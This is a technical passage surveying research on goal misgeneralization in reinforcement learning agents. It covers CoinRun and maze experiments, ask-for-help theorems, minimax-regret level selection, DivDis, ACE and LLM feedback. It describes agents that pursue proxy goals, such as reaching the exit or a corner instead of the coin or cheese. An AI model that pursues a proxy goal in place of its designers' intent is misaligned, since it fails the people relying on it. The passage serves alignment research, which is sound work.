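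They first prove that asking for help isn't enough if the mentor's rule can be arbitrarily complicated. In their example, situations lie along a line divided into many short sections, and the correct action in each section is unrelated to the correct action in any other. If the agent asks in a shrinking proportion of steps, it never asks in most sections and can only guess there. Each wrong guess does little harm, but over a long enough life the wrong guesses make catastrophe nearly certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it every time.

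The agent therefore needs a known class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes do no lasting harm. It also needs an assumption called local generalization. Let x and x′ be two situations, let m(x) be the mentor's action in x, and let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x. Local generalization requires that

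|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation can then do only limited harm, and the limit shrinks as the situations become more alike.

At each step, a standard learning algorithm called Hedge proposes a policy, favouring those that have matched the mentor's past answers. The agent asks the mentor at random with a fixed probability so that Hedge can keep learning. The agent also finds the nearest past situation in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take, and asks if that situation is farther away than a threshold.

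Because the comparison is with situations where the mentor took the same action, the agent may ask for help even in a familiar situation. Suppose the mentor has turned left in a corridor with the coin on the left, and Hedge proposes turning right when the same corridor comes up again. The agent asks because the mentor has never turned right in a similar corridor.

Hedge limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the harm when the actions differ to L times the threshold. From these two limits, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as its lifetime T grows. The proportion of steps on which the agent asks for help also goes to zero.

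How fast this happens depends on n, the number of dimensions in which the agent measures distance. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the extra risk shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the rate of asking like T^(−1/(4n+2)). The theorem's settings also determine how likely the agent is to ask a question at random, and the table shows this probability for a lifetime of a million steps.

| Dimensions | Chance of a random question at each step |
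|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 97% |

Halving this chance requires a lifetime 2^(4n+2) times as long, which is 1,024 times for two dimensions and about 4 trillion times for ten. The theorem shows that the agent becomes self-sufficient in principle, but with more than a few dimensions it may ask on most steps of any realistic lifetime. These settings make the proof work. A practical system could ask less, but the proof would no longer apply to it.

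In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster. Their agent can face infinitely many situations, its actions can have permanent effects, and it is never reset. They prove that its regret and its number of questions both grow more slowly than its lifetime. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward from the same starting point minus the agent's.

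For an agent at the junction, it matters that regret is measured from the starting point. Some earlier definitions compare the agent with a good policy only from wherever the agent has ended up. By that standard, an agent stuck in the wrong arm is performing perfectly, because no policy could collect the coin from there. When regret is measured from the start, an agent that makes a permanent mistake early loses reward from then on, so the theorem can hold only if such mistakes become unlikely.

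The proof has three steps, each showing that a good algorithm for one learning problem gives a good algorithm for a harder one. The first step turns a learner that receives the correct answer every time into one that has to ask for answers. The second adds the distance check, which protects the learner from catastrophe. The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and shows that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns high reward. Earlier guarantees of this kind for agents with mentors assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about each one.

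This agent starts with no experience, and Plaut and colleagues leave agents with earlier training data to future work. It therefore differs from a CoinRun agent that has already learned to run to the right before it gets a mentor. In both of Plaut's theorems, the agent's performance approaches the mentor's, however good or bad that is.

### A distance in which the coin matters

At the junction, the agent will ask in time if a corridor with the coin on the left is far from every corridor where the mentor has turned right, and that depends on what the distance measures.

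Suppose the agent compares 64-by-64 black-and-white images with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. The coin is four bright pixels on a dark background. Moving it changes eight pixels by 1, which gives a distance of √8, or about 2.8. Repainting the walls so that half the pixels change by only 0.1 gives a distance of about 4.5. Different bends along the stem could change 100 pixels by 1, which gives a distance of 10.

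| What the distance compares | Moved coin | Repainted walls | Different bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel | 2.8 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Features that ignore the coin | 0 | Depends on the features | Depends on the features |
| The sides on which the coin and exit lie | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If every pixel counts as a dimension and the agent runs for a million steps, the threshold in Plaut and colleagues' theorem is about 1. The agent asks for help when the coin has moved, but it also asks when it sees new paint or new bends, so it asks in practically every new corridor. Although local generalization holds here, the mentor makes nearly all the decisions.

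If the distance compares features that leave out the coin, the distance between the two kinds of corridor is zero, and the agent still turns right. The mentor takes opposite actions in the two corridors, and copying the wrong one loses the coin. No value of L satisfies the inequality when the distance is zero, so local generalization fails and the theorem doesn't apply.

The last row describes each corridor by two numbers, each −1 or 1, for the side with the coin and the side with the exit. The threshold falls to about 0.004, far below the distance of 2 for a moved coin. Apart from its random questions, the agent now asks at the right junction and ignores the paint. To define this distance, the designers had to know that the positions of the coin and exit might both matter, but they didn't have to say which of the two the agent should reach.

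Plaut and colleagues point out that their algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest relevant example, which a novelty detector could provide. It doesn't need the mapping from situations to points in space. They argue that this makes local generalization easier to satisfy, because a suitable representation only has to exist. That is correct for the proof, but a developer still has to find a detector whose scores behave like distances in that representation. In CoinRun, Deep SVDD's requests for help showed no correlation with the appearance of the coin.

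### What a neural network would have to supply

Each scheme adds something that the ambiguous training data lack, and each fails at the junction if that addition is missing.

| Scheme | What it adds | When it turns right without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | A set of hypotheses that includes the intended goal | Every hypothesis in the set calls for turning right |
| Bayesian imitation | Enough starting weight on the true model of the mentor | The model in which the mentor seeks the coin falls below the cut |
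| Pessimistic agent | Enough starting weight on worlds where new events are disastrous | Those worlds and the coin world fall outside the set it keeps |
| Distance check | A distance in which the relevant changes are large | The corridor looks close to one where the mentor turned right |

None of these additions lets the agent determine whether the designers wanted the coin. In all four cases, it is enough that the coin remains a possible goal or that its position counts as a difference.

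A trained network doesn't normally provide a set of hypotheses. It computes only one of the functions that would have fitted the training data. Developers can train an ensemble and treat its members as the set, but all of them may seek the exit rather than the coin. If the answers are free of error, such an ensemble still asks at most N − 1 questions, but it is no longer guaranteed to avoid mistakes. Some researchers train members to disagree with each other on unlabelled data from deployment, which could produce a member that seeks the coin.

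Bayesian schemes require the agent's 2% doubt about the goal to last through training, and a policy network's action probabilities may not preserve it. If developers treat those probabilities as the weights of hypotheses, the theorems no longer apply to the agent. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only for very simple model classes. They hope that approximations will keep its good behaviour but haven't shown that any does.

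Developers can measure the distance between any two inputs by comparing a network's internal features for them. Whether these distances satisfy local generalization depends on the task the network was trained on. A network trained in the ambiguous corridors may have features that leave out the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suspected of their CoinRun agent. Measured with such features, the corridors where the agent most needs help may be the closest to those it was trained in. Features from a network trained on other tasks might represent the coin, but developers would have to test this on corridors where the coin has moved.

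## Training in situations where the two goals differ

Developers who can build corridors with the coin on the left can train the agent there, rewarding it for reaching the coin, instead of waiting for it to ask about them. An agent that turns right then earns nothing in those corridors, so the training data no longer fit both goals equally well. The practical difficulties are working out how many such levels the agent needs and finding them when nobody knows which proxy goal to worry about.

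### Mixing moved coins into CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly during training. They then tested each agent on levels with randomly placed coins and counted how often it missed the coin and continued to the end of the level. They separately counted how often agents died or got stuck on the training levels, to distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal.

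The smallest nonzero share they tried was 2%, or about 2,000 levels in 100,000. This made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe the 2% share as preventing goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, which slightly overstates the result because some failures remained at 2%.

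Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if it could not see it. Even the agent trained with no moved coins missed the coin less often than that. This agent may therefore have responded slightly to the coin, which fits poorly with the suggestion by Trinh and colleagues that their own CoinRun agent had no representation of it.

Moving the reward only a short distance doesn't work as well. In the maze where the cheese had always been in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues let it appear anywhere within a region around that corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Placing the cheese two squares from the corner rules out the goal "go to the corner" but not "go to the upper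 right and look for cheese there".

### Average reward and worst-case regret

Training levels that distinguish the two goals have little effect on an agent's average reward if they are rare. If one training corridor in 1,000 has the coin on the left and the exit on the right, an agent that always heads for the exit still averages a reward of 0.999. Learning to seek the coin would raise this by only 0.001.

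Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent to reduce regret instead. An agent's regret in a level is the best expected return that any policy could get there, minus the agent's own expected return. (Plaut and colleagues compared the agent with its mentor rather than with the best possible policy.) In a corridor with the coin on the left, the exit-seeking agent gets 0 but could have got 1, so its regret is 1.

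| Share of corridors with the coin on the left | Exit-seeking agent's average reward | Its regret in its worst corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 0.99999 | 1 |

In every row, a coin-seeking agent would have an average reward of 1 and zero regret. The minimax regret objective is to find the policy whose highest regret is as low as possible. An adversary, in practice a program that selects training levels, looks for levels where the agent's regret is highest. As long as the agent heads for the exit, the adversary can keep choosing corridors with the coin on the left, however rare they are otherwise.

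Choosing the levels with the lowest reward, rather than the highest regret, fails if some levels are impossible. In a corridor with a wall across the stem, every agent earns 0, so an adversary that minimizes reward will choose it and the agent will learn nothing. An adversary that maximizes regret will avoid that corridor, because the agent's regret there is also 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing reward in mazes, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the levels their adversaries stored in most runs, compared with about 18% of the usual randomly generated mazes. The resulting agents did badly even in mazes with the cheese in its usual place.

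### What the theorems guarantee

Training never finds exactly the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it finds a policy within a margin ε of the best. They scale rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training.

Their first theorem concerns training for average reward. If α is no greater than ε, some policy within the margin is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but does badly on the intended goal. To prove this, they construct a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses no reward in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.1% and ε is 1%, the exit-seeking agent is well within the margin, but it will miss every coin in a deployment where the coin is always on the left.

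Like the lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, this theorem shows only that a bad outcome is possible. But the lemma assumes that the two goals never differ in training situations, while the theorem also covers training where they occasionally do.

The second theorem says that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for any mixture of the levels available to the adversary. The proof has three steps:

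1. The adversary could have chosen the deployment levels, so the agent's average regret there is no higher than its worst-case regret.
2. If the agent can see everything relevant about a level, some policy does the best possible thing in each one. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
3. The trained agent is within ε of that, so it loses at most ε in deployment.

The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. Suppose some corridors have a bend that hides the coin until after the junction. If the coin is equally likely to be on either side, no policy can get its average regret there below 0.5. An agent can then lose up to 0.5 in ordinary corridors, where it can see the coin, without raising its worst-case regret. The theorem for this setting adds this extra loss to ε. The researchers suggest that an existing refinement of the objective could remove the problem.

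### Searching for hard levels

No practical method finds the worst level exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing training levels, all with PPO:

- Domain randomization draws every level at random from a fixed mixture, as in ordinary training.
- Prioritized level replay draws new levels from the same mixture but stores those with the highest estimated regret, up to 4,096 of them. The agent trains on the stored levels.
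- ACCEL does the same and also makes altered copies of the levels the agent has just trained on, for example by adding a wall or moving the starting point. It stores the copies that have high regret.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it could produce more distinguishing levels only after it had encountered one.

The researchers used three maze environments modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100%. The last column of the table gives the approximate share at which domain randomization stopped producing the wrong goal.

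| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

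Two of these figures are well above the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun, so developers can't assume that a percentage that is safe for one task is safe for another.

The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels than domain randomization. In Cheese in the Corner, when the share of distinguishing levels was 1%, every regret-based method produced agents that sought the cheese, but domain randomization did not. ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero.

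Going by the settings the researchers list, a run of domain randomization in the corner maze involved about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels had the cheese away from its usual place, the agent met roughly 16,000 of them and still learned to go to the corner. When the share was 1 in 100,000, ACCEL would have drawn only about 16 such levels in a whole run, but it could store, copy and return to them. ACCEL took about 80 minutes to run, compared with about 40 for domain randomization on the same hardware.

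Longer training with domain randomization was a poor substitute for regret-based training. In Cheese on a Dish, extending it beyond 200 million steps gradually corrected the agent when the two goals differed in 0.1% of training levels. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps left the agent worse than most of the regret-based agents were after 200 million.

The format of the agent's input also affected the results. The input was a stack of grids, and in the main experiments six grids marked the dish and one marked the cheese. The researchers repeated the dish grid to make the proxy easier to learn. With a single dish grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust at low shares. The shares in the table therefore depend on inductive bias as well as on the task.

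### Where the search fails

As levels where the two goals differed became rarer, every method except ACCEL with exact regret eventually produced agents that pursued the proxy in at least one environment. When the original mixture had no such levels, ACCEL failed too, unless the researchers let it make changes that created them. One version could move the cheese to a random place in the maze, and it produced agents that pursued the cheese even when every original level had it in the corner. The designers had to let the program move the cheese, but they didn't have to suspect that agents would learn to go to the corner.

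Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in a single maze layout with the cheese in 122 different positions. Better search methods and higher shares of distinguishing levels helped agents reach the cheese in more positions, but some agents that had mostly learned to seek it still failed when it was in certain places.

The other weak point is measuring regret. The exact calculation used a program that solved each maze, and developers won't have such a program for a complicated task. The practical alternative is to subtract the agent's current average score in a level from the highest score it has ever achieved there. In a corridor with the coin on the left, an agent that turns right at the junction with probability 0.9999 gets the coin about once in 10,000 attempts. Until it first does, its highest score and its average are both 0, so its estimated regret is also 0, the same as in a corridor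 that is impossible to solve. An agent's confidence in the proxy can thus keep the search for training levels from finding the conflict, just as it can keep an ask trigger from firing.

This estimate worked fairly well in the two cheese mazes, but in Keys and Chests it was so inaccurate that ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. The researchers think this is because chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high score there by chance.

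More recent work on choosing training levels still addresses this problem. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) seeks better estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that regret can't be calculated exactly in complex environments because that requires the optimal policy, and selects levels by "learnability" instead. This favours levels the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered.

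Learnability is a sensible way to choose levels for teaching skills, since an agent gains little from levels that are far too hard. It could be a poor way to find levels that expose wrong goals, though. A confident exit-seeking agent almost never collects a coin on the left, so the corridor would score low on learnability. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list learnability among the approaches whose effect on goal misgeneralization nobody had studied by 2025.

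### If the levels or the rewards are missing

Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't assume that developers know the proxy goal or can recognize in advance which levels distinguish it from the intended goal. They still assume that developers can train in those levels once the search has found them, and that the reward there is reliable.

The first assumption is realistic where developers have a good simulator or a model that can generate environments. It fails if nothing available before deployment separates the goals, and for this case the researchers refer to Trinh and colleagues' work on asking a mentor. Training doesn't help the ask trigger here, so the trigger has all the difficulties it had in CoinRun.

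If the second assumption fails, searching for high regret can do harm. Suppose the designers carelessly wrote the reward as "reach the end of the right arm", which was correct in every corridor they had seen. Under this reward, a coin-seeking agent has a regret of 1 when the coin is on the left. The search would repeatedly select those corridors and train the agent to stop seeking the coin. Domain randomization would apply the same wrong correction much less often.

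Rewards are most likely to be wrong in unusual situations, which are also the ones the search looks for. A person could check the levels it selects before the agent trains on them, or show the agent what to do there. Either way, the program that selects levels defers to a person by asking for help before deployment, when mistakes do little harm. This is practical only if the search returns few enough distinct cases for a person to review. Another approach, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest for future work, is to treat the intended goal as unsettled in rare levels and encourage behaviour that is safe under that uncertainty.

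### The coverage objection

Plaut thinks more varied training is probably useful but can't solve the problem. Developers of a sufficiently general agent can't train it in every situation it might meet. The world also keeps changing, so an agent may eventually face something that wasn't possible when it was trained. Developers could include vases in the coffee robot's training, but they would always leave out some other object.

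The situations missing from training can be ordinary. Plaut cites a US National Transportation Safety Board report on a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, partly because the car could not identify pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crosswalk.

Training can correct a goal without covering every possible situation, although the objection is right that complete coverage is impractical. Suppose the corridor has 20 features besides the coin, such as a lamp or a door, and each can be on the left or the right. There are over a million ways to arrange them, but a single corridor with the coin on the left and all 20 features on the right is enough to penalize every goal of the form "go to this feature". Similarly, the CoinRun agents did better with randomly placed coins after training in which a small share of levels had moved coins.

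That one corridor would not rule out more complicated goals, such as "go to the coin if the lamp is on the right, and otherwise to the door". No limited set of levels can rule out all of these, so developers must rely on inductive bias to make them unlikely. The blind spots in the corner maze, and the agents that looked for cheese only near one corner, show that networks sometimes learn such in-between rules.

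Coverage also depends on what the search can vary. The minimax regret guarantee holds for any mixture of the available levels, but not for other levels. If the simulator has no vases, even a perfect adversary cannot put one in front of the robot. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect search to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare situations with high regret. Better search may help with unforeseen combinations of familiar things, but it would be less useful for changes in the world after training or for cases where nobody has decided what the reward should be.

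There is therefore still a strong case for searching before deployment for situations where the two goals differ, but Plaut's objection refutes any claim that this search makes asking for help unnecessary.

### Correcting the goal or learning to ask

The agents in these experiments could not ask for help, and the researchers measured the agents' rewards but not their confidence. When training succeeded, the agents learned the right goal for the conflict they had trained on. An agent that has learned to turn left for the coin no longer needs a mentor at that junction, but the training does not reward it for hesitating when a different pair of goals conflicts.

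Training on too few levels that distinguish the two goals could make an agent less likely to ask for help. When the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of training levels, the agent in the corner maze still went to the corner, even after thousands of those levels. A novelty detector trained on the same levels might treat displaced cheese as familiar. The agent would then still have the wrong goal but would have lost one of the few signals that could prompt it to ask. Developers who add distinguishing levels should therefore check that the agent's behaviour has changed before relying on a detector trained on those levels.

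Developers could instead use distinguishing situations to teach the agent to ask. If the coin always earns the reward, an agent that can see the coin has no reason to ask, because asking lowers its return and turning left doesn't. Asking is worthwhile only if the reward varies. Suppose the coin earns 1 in half of the training runs, the exit earns 1 in the other half, and the agent can't tell which from what it sees. If asked, a mentor who knows will choose the correct turn, but asking subtracts 0.1 from the agent's return. The table gives the agent's average return for each choice at the junction.

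| Corridor | Turn left | Turn right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and exit both on the right | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Coin on the left, exit on the right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The best policy is to turn right without asking when the goals agree and to ask when they conflict. This training requires situations where the goals differ and a list of goals to reward. Because developers don't have to decide in advance which goal the agent should pursue in deployment, they don't need a reliable reward for the intended goal.

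Whether the agent learns to ask also depends on how often each goal is rewarded and how often the goals conflict. If the exit earned the reward in 98% of runs, turning right would earn 0.98 on average in the second corridor, and the agent would learn not to ask unless the penalty for asking were below 0.02. If only one corridor in 1,000 contained a conflict, learning to ask there would raise the average return by only 0.0004 in the evenly split case, so developers would need to make these conflicts more common.

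The closest experimental evidence comes from the image-based reference policy of Trinh and colleagues. Its requests for help show that rewards in situations where the two goals differ can teach an agent when to ask. But the coin was the intended goal in all of its training levels, so the policy may have learned only to treat coins as a reason to ask. To find out whether an agent can learn to notice conflicts in general, researchers would have to train it on several kinds of conflict and test it on a kind not included in training.

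## Information from mentors, instructions and deployment data

Developers who can't reward the agent in corridors with the coin on the left may still be able to give it information about those corridors. A mentor can take the turn there, or someone can photograph the deployment corridors beforehand. The developers can state what they want, or admit that they checked their reward only in the training corridors. Before deployment, they can also examine what the agent has learned. Some of this information shows which goal the developers intended. Some shows that two goals conflict, which is all an agent has to know to ask for help in time.

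### One reply at the junction

The agent assigns a probability of 0.98 to the exit being the goal and 0.02 to the coin. If the coin is on the left but the exit is not, and a reliable mentor turns left, the agent can rule out the exit. The mentor's replies in ordinary corridors leave these odds unchanged, as training there did.

If the mentor takes the wrong turn 5% of the time, a left turn is 19 times as likely when the goal is the coin as when it is the exit. One left turn lowers the probability that the goal is the exit from 98% to 72%, a second lowers it to 12%, and a third to under 1%. Even a mentor who makes occasional mistakes can therefore correct a strong preference for the exit with a few replies, provided they come from corridors where the coin and the exit lie in different directions.

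A mentor's reply only helps the agent choose between goals it is already considering. In CoinRun, getting the coin and reaching the exit both call for running right until the agent gets near the coin, so many of the mentor's single actions fit both goals. Turning left fits getting the coin, but it also fits the goal "keep away from the exit", which the words "get the coin" would exclude.

The agents in the mentor experiments couldn't use information from one level in later levels, because the researchers treated each level in isolation. Plaut proposes letting agents learn from the mentor's demonstrations, starting with existing methods in CoinRun. As far as he knew, nobody had studied this as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

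Late requests for help would be more valuable if the agent could learn between levels. The CoinRun agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. If the mentor then goes back for the coin, the demonstration contains the information that training lacked, and the agent might use it in every later level. But the agent might instead learn, for example, to run to the wall first and then turn back. Learning afterwards also can't prevent irreparable harm from the agent's first mistake.

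### Getting help to an agent that doesn't ask

A confident agent may never ask the mentor, so developers could arrange for help that doesn't depend on its confidence. The simplest way is to make it ask at random. Suppose one deployment corridor in 1,000 has the coin on the left, and the agent asks in 5% of all corridors. On average, it will take the wrong turn 19 times before it first asks in a corridor with the coin on the left. By then it will have asked about 1,000 questions, nearly all of them in corridors where turning right achieves both goals.

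Developers could instead schedule the help, for example by having the mentor handle the first corridors after deployment. This prevents mistakes during that period, but a short period will probably miss the conflict. At the same rate of one in 1,000, the first 100 corridors have about a 10% chance of including a coin on the left. The mentor would have to handle about 3,000 corridors to raise that chance to 95%. It might be better to bring the mentor back whenever the agent starts work in a new building, though this only covers changes that somebody knows about.

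The mentor could also watch the agent and step in without being asked. Plaut argues that constant human supervision becomes impractical as the number of AI systems grows, and that people may react too slowly to check every action before the agent takes it. Another AI system could supervise instead, but it might misgeneralize too. In the T-shaped corridor, a mentor who waits for a visible mistake would step in too late, so the agent would have to announce its turn and pause, which would slow it down at every junction.

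### Classifiers that disagree on purpose

Developers can often collect images from deployment before they know the correct labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses such unlabelled images to find different rules that fit the same training data. Its example is a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier could have learned to recognize either the animal or the background, and these two rules would classify a photograph of a cow in the desert differently.

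Their method, DivDis, works as follows:

1. Build a network with a shared body and several "heads", each of which gives its own answer.
2. Train every head to give the right answers on the labelled training images.
3. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled images.
4. Rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree about them.
5. Ask a person to label a few images from the top of the list, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

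Independence in step 3 means that knowing one head's output doesn't help predict the other's, which makes it more likely that they use different features. This is different from maximum disagreement. If one head outputs "cow" exactly when the other outputs "camel", they disagree about every image but may be using the same feature. An optional extra term keeps the overall mix of outputs realistic, so that a head can't label every image "cow".

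Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds in which every training image showed a waterbird on water or a landbird on land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background:

| Method, with two heads or two networks | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then choosing the better network with labels | 36.0% |
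| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both of its networks had learned to rely on the background, so neither was a good choice. DivDis benefited more from labels because it had already produced a suitable alternative. With four labels from the new conditions, it also did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

The gains were smaller in other tests. On images of possible tumours from a hospital that had supplied no training data, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of the other methods. On a set of celebrity photographs where the misleading feature was only partly reliable in training, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when developers tuned it using labels for each group and 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

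DivDis relies on unlabelled images in which the competing features predict different labels. For the bird test, Lee and colleagues used images that included waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If every photograph of the deployment corridors showed the coin and exit together, the method would have no examples for training a coin head and an exit head to make different predictions.

Lee and colleagues keep one head and discard the rest, but an agent could keep them all and ask for help when they disagree. It would need no labels for this, since the mentor would supply the answer then. Their experiments did not test this, and the agent could ask too many questions. On a simple task with points on a plane, 20 heads covered the whole range of straight-line rules that fitted the data. An agent with that many heads might ask about conflicts between rules that no designer would find plausible.

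### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun in 2023. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), looks for different reward functions that fit the training levels. They knew of no earlier work that had used this kind of diversification in reinforcement learning.

The agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations earned reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly running right, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward in these levels. ACE compared the saved images with the labelled ones from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

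A person could then choose between the two reward functions by looking at two images, each showing a situation that scored highly under one of them. This choice supplies one bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. The researchers also tested a "prudent" agent, which received no human choice and maximized the average of the two functions.

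| Agent | Coins collected in 50,000 levels |
|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement, because the final agent beat random movement by 16.20 percentage points, compared with 3.63 for the standard agent. The final agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. But in one level it went back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind, which is better evidence that its goal had changed.

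The comparison with the standard agent isn't quite fair, because only the ACE agents learned from levels with moved coins. Comparing the two ACE agents is more informative. If their training was otherwise alike, the human choice added about six percentage points.

The prudent agent could do fairly well without choosing between the two reward functions, because a CoinRun agent can often get the coin and then carry on to the right. At the T-junction it can't both get the coin and go right, so averaging the two functions gives it no reason to prefer either turn, and it would need to ask for help.

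ACE also needs to explore the new levels before anyone has settled the goal. This is harmless in a game, where running into lava only ends the level, but might not be for a robot. The method must find the right reward function, and a person must be able to recognize it from an image. The paper doesn't explain how the proprietary algorithm arrives at its two reward functions, so outsiders can't easily judge how often it would find the right pair on other problems. Armstrong and colleagues expect ACE to solve many similar problems, but they tested it only on CoinRun.

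### Telling the agent what to do

Anyone who understands the instruction "get the coin" knows that the goal is the coin and not the exit, but a standard CoinRun agent receives only images. Adding the instruction to its input might not help, because if the instruction is the same in every training level, the network can ignore it and still earn full reward. The same is true if the developers alternate it with "go to the exit" but keep the coin and exit in the same place. The agent needs levels where different instructions call for different actions, or earlier training that has taught it what a coin is.

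A language model has had such training, so developers can use it to turn an instruction into feedback for another agent. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo in the maze game where Langosco and colleagues had trained a mouse to find cheese near the upper right corner:

1. They trained the mouse with the ordinary reward for two-thirds of its 75 million steps.
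2. They gave GPT-4 a text description of the mazes and the mouse's paths, told it that the mouse should get the cheese, and asked how this might fail in other settings.
3. They followed its suggestion to move the cheese and recorded 158 of the mouse's runs in the new mazes.
4. They showed GPT-4 pairs of runs and asked which it preferred. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, because GPT-4 tended to favour the run it saw last.
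5. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used it as the reward for the rest of the mouse's training in the original mazes.

In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse's training could not distinguish the cheese from its location. This is encouraging for spotting conflicts in advance, but in the published example, the cheese's position is one of eight possible problems GPT-4 suggested, alongside maze size, irregular shapes and fake cheeses. The researchers already knew which one mattered, but developers who didn't would have to investigate all eight.

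The feedback improved the mouse's performance with moved cheese for seven of the ten sizes of training region. It made no difference for the other three, including size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner during training. The largest gain came at size 4, where the cheese's position varied enough in training for the mouse to be corrected but not enough for it to learn the right goal by itself.

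The failure at size 1 follows from step 5, which returned the mouse to mazes where the cheese was always in the corner. GPT-4 had used the intended goal to compare runs in mazes where that goal and the proxy led to different places, and the reward model could penalize going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. But that penalty never applied in the mazes used in step 5, so training there could not teach the mouse to tell the two goals apart.

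Nait El Barj and Sautory also found that GPT-4 was better at judging paths than finding them. It correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, in a test where half the paths did. It solved only 10% of the mazes it tried, all of them needing three moves or fewer. Developers have long since replaced GPT-4, and newer models would probably judge the paths more accurately. A better judge still wouldn't fix the problem at size 1, because the mouse would have no chance to act on the judge's decisions.

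The researchers intended their method for cases where developers can't get rewards in the new mazes or can't change the training mazes, but they still had to run the mouse in the new mazes to collect examples for GPT-4. Developers who can also train in the new mazes could use the language model's preferences as the reward there, so the feedback would apply directly to the conflict.

### A reward that the designers checked only in training

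Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. The robot also needs to know which situations the designer was considering, so that it can work out which true rewards could have led the designer to write this one.

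Their central assumption is that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training. Let V be the true reward the robot can expect in training if it follows the written reward. Then

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

where β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot combines this probability with its starting beliefs about the true reward, using Bayes' rule.

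Suppose the designers of the corridor agent write a reward for reaching the coin. In training, an agent that follows this reward turns right and reaches both the coin and the exit, so V is 1 whether the true goal is the coin or the exit. The written reward therefore gives no evidence for one goal over the other, and the agent's initial odds between them don't change.

A robot that could read the designers' formula and plan from it would correctly turn left, since they wrote "coin" and meant it. A CoinRun agent never sees the formula. It sees only the rewards that the formula produces in training, and a formula that rewarded reaching the exit would have produced the same ones. This evidence warrants doubt about the goal. Inverse reward design gives the robot that doubt, whereas ordinary training may remove it.

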